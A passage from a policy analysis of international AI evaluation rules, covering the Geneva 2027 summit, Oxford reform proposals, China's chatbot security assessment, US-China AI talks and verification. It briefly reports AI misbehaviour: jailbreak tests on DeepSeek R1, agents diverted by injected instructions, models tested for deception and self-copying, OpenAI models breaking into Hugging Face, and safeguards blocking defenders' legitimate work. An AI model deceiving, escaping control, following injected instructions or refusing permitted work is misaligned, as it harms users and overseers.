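The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help to explain why. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This supports the defenders of a wide agenda, at least on what governments want. But the two aims overlap, because a country that trains its own evaluators gains both.

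A UN panel of 40 scientists presented its first report at the Dialogue, warning that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence. The report therefore gives governments a reason to test early but does not advise them to make tests compulsory.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, held its AI for Good summit in the same city that week. It ran a workshop there on comparing AI models, and a Chinese research academy used the summit to launch an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods. Because nearly every country belongs to the ITU, a test method that it adopted would have a better claim to count as an international standard in trade law than one from the ten-member network of AI safety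 institutes. But agreement among so many members would probably take much longer.

The Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that. At a private discussion that the Brookings Institution helped organise in late July, participants generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed in addition to the government institutes. Several wanted these evaluators to assess models continuously, because models change after release.

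### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society are to take part, with open consultations beforehand.

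Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory for ten years, is leading preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. The government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government may accept sponsorship, but says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

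These plans do not yet include a commitment on evaluation. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, has said that international governance of AI is good if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). He has also said that governance must work in practice and that developing countries must be able to take part in AI (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

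A minimal agreement could still be useful. For example, companies could promise to publish who independently tested each new frontier model and how many days the testers had before launch. This would take developers very little effort, and outsiders could easily see who had failed to publish. It would also have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The Oxford proposals

The series has no charter or permanent staff, so each host largely decides what to carry over from the last summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance programme, proposed changing this. Its 30 authors included a Google DeepMind employee and several Chinese researchers, and not all 30 endorsed every recommendation.

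They wanted to split participation into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the most advanced AI and include the leading countries and companies, though the companies might only be observers. Track 2 would cover AI's public benefits and be open to many more countries. A small permanent team would work alongside each host's own staff.

The memo proposed that the previous, current and next hosts plan together, using a multi-year agenda that a Track 1 committee would update. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress and discuss new research. The memo also recommended regular contact with the network of AI safety institutes, which could supply technical knowledge.

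| Proposal | What it could do for evaluations | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | Let a small group negotiate access for testers and common thresholds | Not adopted |
| Lasting secretariat | Keep a record of who tested which model, and press companies that miss deadlines | Not adopted, though Swiss officials are considering how to put the series on a firmer footing |
| Coordinated agendas | Bring unfinished work, such as Seoul's risk thresholds, back to the next summit | Partly adopted: hosts cooperate, but each still sets its own agenda |
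| Technical meetings between summits | Let testers compare results and update methods as models change | Not part of the series, though the institutes' network does some of this separately |

Cooperation between hosts has made the most progress. Switzerland prepared its bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and Swissinfo reported that Switzerland would also work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the proposals in July, found that the series still relied on informal arrangements and an improvised secretariat, and renewed the call for all four changes.

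Meetings between summits look especially useful because the summits are getting further apart. The New Delhi and Geneva summits will be sixteen months apart. The UN's scientific panel reported that the amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, the amount would grow about fivefold to sixteenfold between the two summits, and a test that ministers endorsed in New Delhi could be far too easy by the time they meet in Geneva.

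Two tracks would be harder to arrange because someone would have to decide which countries belong in the first. Lucia Velasco, the lead author, asked in Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country that has hardly any AI development. The lunch at Evian roughly matched her idea by bringing together leading companies and a few governments, but China was absent and the leaders' statements contained no agreement on testing dangerous abilities.

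If the first track is small, importing states could also have to accept tests written by host states and their companies. But the 2025 memo suggests that countries could qualify through their AI laws as well as their AI industries. A country like Australia, which has no frontier developer, would have a stronger claim to join if it had already passed an evaluation rule.

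## How many countries must adopt the rule, and whether China and the United States are among them

The number of countries with an evaluation rule is a poor guide to how much AI development their laws can cover. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A US law regulating the training of models on US soil could therefore cover roughly 75% of that computing power, while similar laws in every country except the United States and China would together cover about 10%.

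Countries that import AI matter much more as customers than as developers. Which countries must adopt the rule therefore depends on whether it is supposed to control what developers sell or what they do before they sell it.

### Three coalitions

| Members | Developers bound through sales | Developers bound through location | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing states only | Any that sell to their residents | Their own few, such as Mistral and Cohere | Training, internal use and sales in the United States and China; downloaded models |
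| Importing states and the United States | The same, plus any that sell to Americans | Also OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Training, internal use and sales in China; downloaded Chinese models |
| Importing states, the United States and China | The same, plus any that sell in China | Also DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI | Copies people have already downloaded; secret state projects; developers that move to a non-member |

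With the right law, American officials could enter OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, question its engineers and stop a training run before the model was finished. Australian officials could not, even if thirty more importing states adopted the rule, but a developer would then have more revenue at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that Australia provides 2% of a developer's revenue and thirty importing states together provide 50%. The company could ignore Australia's request to see how it tests its internal models, but it would probably show something to the thirty states. If it hid a model that it never meant to sell, though, none of them would have an inspector on site to notice.

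Adoption by the United States and China matters most to people who fear that a model will escape human control before it is sold. Suppose that 70% of all AI risk arises at that stage and is spread in proportion to computing power, of which the United States has 75%. Suppose also that a good inspection law prevents 80% of the risk within its reach. An American law would then prevent 42% of the total risk (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8), and a Chinese law would prevent about 8% more. Rules on sales in importing countries would prevent none of the risk that arises before sale. These assumptions are rough, since one careless laboratory could be more dangerous than its share of the world's chips suggests.

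China's adoption of the rule matters more if the concern is criminals using downloaded models. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and no American law can stop a company in Beijing from publishing one.

If China adopted the rule, it would mainly bind Chinese companies. It would do little to bind American developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models to the public in mainland China.

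The United States does not yet use the power it has as home to major AI companies. Its testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements, which it made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. One of the bills before Congress would go much further and put government evaluators inside the companies.

### What China already requires

China has had a compulsory test since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers nearly every general chatbot. The process goes roughly like this:

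1. The developer tests its own service, or hires someone to do so, against a standard that lists 31 risks. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.
2. The developer files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there put their own questions to the model.
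3. The regulator's national office reviews the file and adds the service to a public register.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

The 31 risks include terrorism and violence, but also discrimination, breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets and anything contrary to "core socialist values". The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many of the officials' questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

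The Chinese test measures whether a finished service gives acceptable answers, not whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities. Evaluators have to test a model with its safeguards off to find out whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A service could refuse 95% of forbidden questions and pass, and people who download the underlying model could then remove the refusals. The 2024 text of the standard advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

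Unlike Britain and the United States, China has a regulator that routinely decides whether a chatbot may launch. Adding a test of whether a chatbot helps users with pathogens to the existing standard would probably be easier than passing a new law.

The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use that do not provide a service to the Chinese public. Although China is a host state, this rule mostly regulates what companies offer, as an importing state's rule would. That may change if, as Cheung and Wang expect, Beijing starts to review frontier models before developers publish the weights.

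### What outsiders know about Chinese models

Chinese developers have published little about their models' dangerous abilities. None of the three that signed the Seoul commitments met the deadline for a safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that covered red-teaming. DeepSeek then published more than most. Its September 2025 paper in *Nature* on the R1 model came with results on harmful answers and jailbreaks, but no study of whether R1 helped novices make weapons. Companies may run such tests without publishing the results.

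The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has done the fullest Chinese work on these dangers. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, and tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, deception, self-copying and helping with biological and chemical weapons. Some models crossed the framework's "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, but none crossed a "red line". No law required any developer to act on the results.

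Foreign tests of Chinese open-weight models found weak safeguards in 2025. In January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them. In September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks.

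Cisco's similar result is useful support for CAISI's, because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed 96% of Cisco's prompts, which suggests that American open-weight developers had weak safeguards too.

Users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so its abilities are the bigger worry. The abilities of downloadable models have grown fast. In July 2026 government testers ranked Kimi K3 behind the leading American closed models at hacking, but by November Zhipu's newest model reportedly came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

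### The talks between Trump and Xi

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former American official, called the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, the second round of talks never took place.

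Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China confirmed this in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The paper noted that this shifted the subject from rivalry between the two states to a threat they share.

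That is a promising start for an evaluation rule, because both governments benefit from testing whether a model helps terrorists. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, told Hass that both countries worry about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons.

In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)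 reported that both governments confirmed the channel but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that a human should be involved before any major military operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

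Nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced requires anyone to test a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### American opposition to international rules

Trump kept rejecting international regulation in public while his Treasury secretary negotiated. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before he met Xi, he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

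Reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's Turkish-language report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist regulation". If he objects only to globalist regulation, he might still sign an American rule.

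The United States could join importing states in requiring evaluations without signing a treaty with them. If Congress passed its own strong evaluation law, American developers would face tests at home as well as abroad, and governments could agree later on how to accept one another's results. Trump's speeches therefore hurt the prospects for a treaty more than the prospects for parallel national laws.

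Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) covers a report published on 10 November by AI100, a Stanford University project. According to the article, AI100 found that international safety talks since Bletchley had brought no progress, that the declarations had no legal force, and that setting rules for AI's risks would be possible only if the United States and China cooperated. The criticism of the declarations is fair. The claim about cooperation is too strong for rules on sale, since the EU already enforces one without either country's help, but it is much more plausible for rules on training.

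### China's own organisation

China has been building a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No major Western democracy was among the 29. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam as later signatories. Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement.

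The agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC, an association of communications authorities in the former Soviet region, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these is a duty to test models, and China's foreign ministry wants WAICO to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

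WAICO could one day write a shared safety test as a technical standard, but some members are wary of safety rules. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

WAICO has a clear attraction for many importing states. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasted Chinese models that anyone can download with American ones that customers rent and that Washington had just shown it could cut off. A country that joins WAICO mainly for cheap AI will be reluctant to refuse Chinese models that fail a test.

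The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer and deals mainly with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In June the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which leaves some room for a common test, but neither organisation is working on a compulsory one.

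### Should anyone wait for China?

The argument for waiting is that rules on American developers would help Chinese developers, who would then set the terms for everyone else. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

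Some evidence supports this worry. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. If an evaluation rule made American models even more restrictive, more defenders would presumably do the same.

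How much room the United States has depends on the size of its lead, and estimates of that lead quickly go out of date. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". In March the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but a small gap in what users prefer can hide a larger one in difficult work. The House committee's comparison in November provides the best current figure, and it implies a gap of about five months in writing exploits. The gap may be longer or shorter for other abilities, and American companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell.

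If the American lead over China is five months, a rule that delays each American release by 30 days, the longest period of early access in Trump's voluntary scheme, would leave American products about four months ahead. The lead would not keep shrinking, because engineers can work on the next model while testers examine the last one. If a rule slowed development itself by 10% and China did not slow down as well, the United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead every year, and all of it in a little over four years.

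Even a one-month loss may be too high an estimate. The White House accused groups based mainly in China of large-scale campaigns to distil American models. These groups cannot copy a model from its public service until the developer releases it, so delaying a release in America would also delay some of the copying.

A five-month lead is therefore enough for a few weeks of testing, but not for a long American slowdown that China does not match. It is also far too short for the United States to delay its own tests until there is a treaty. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, and their officials took until September, most of five months, to hold the first one.

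A country that imports AI models has even less reason to wait for others to adopt the rule. Australia, for example, has no lead in AI to lose, and its rule would apply to hosted Chinese and American models on the same terms. It does risk leakage if customers respond by downloading an untested model.

### How rivals could check each other

Edelman said the talks between China and the United States rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust. A rule that binds both countries would have to work even if each expected the other to cheat. The understanding on military AI would not work under those conditions, because nobody outside a command centre can see whether an officer or a machine approved a strike.

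Some people at the UN conference Edelman attended wanted a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. He was doubtful, partly because international organisations may move even more slowly than governments and partly because companies, not states, develop most AI. AI models would also be harder to track than uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh and count, because an engineer can copy a model onto a set of hard drives.

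For an evaluation rule, inspectors would need at least four things:

- **A trigger they can detect.** The rule could apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot tell what runs in them. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI chips store occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of how it had used its chips.
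- **Proof that the tested model is the one in use.** Testers could record a digital fingerprint of its parameters, which would no longer match if anyone changed them.
- **A way to test without giving away secrets.** Officials from both countries could watch the test on a sealed computer in the developer's own country. They would also have to protect the questions, since a good set of questions about pathogens could itself help someone make one.
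- **An agreed response to cheating.** The simplest is that the other country may suspend its own obligations.

Suspicion would make each of these harder. When the United States agreed to let China buy some advanced chips in 2026, it required the chips to pass through American territory for testing, and Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them there. They would worry at least as much about Americans handling the parameters of DeepSeek's next model.

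The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can download and test most leading Chinese models, but Chinese officials cannot download the best American ones. China would therefore learn more than the United States if each inspected the other's released models. Inspecting unreleased models would benefit the two more equally, but both countries guard those models most closely.

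Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Trump and Xi have started with something closer to the last step, a channel for reporting incidents. That is reasonable, because some incidents are hard to hide. Hugging Face's staff knew they were under attack, and an American company would often notice if a Chinese model broke into its servers. But if a dangerous model misbehaves only inside its developer's laboratory, there is no victim abroad to report it. Either government could leave that incident out of its reports, and without inspectors the other would probably never find out.
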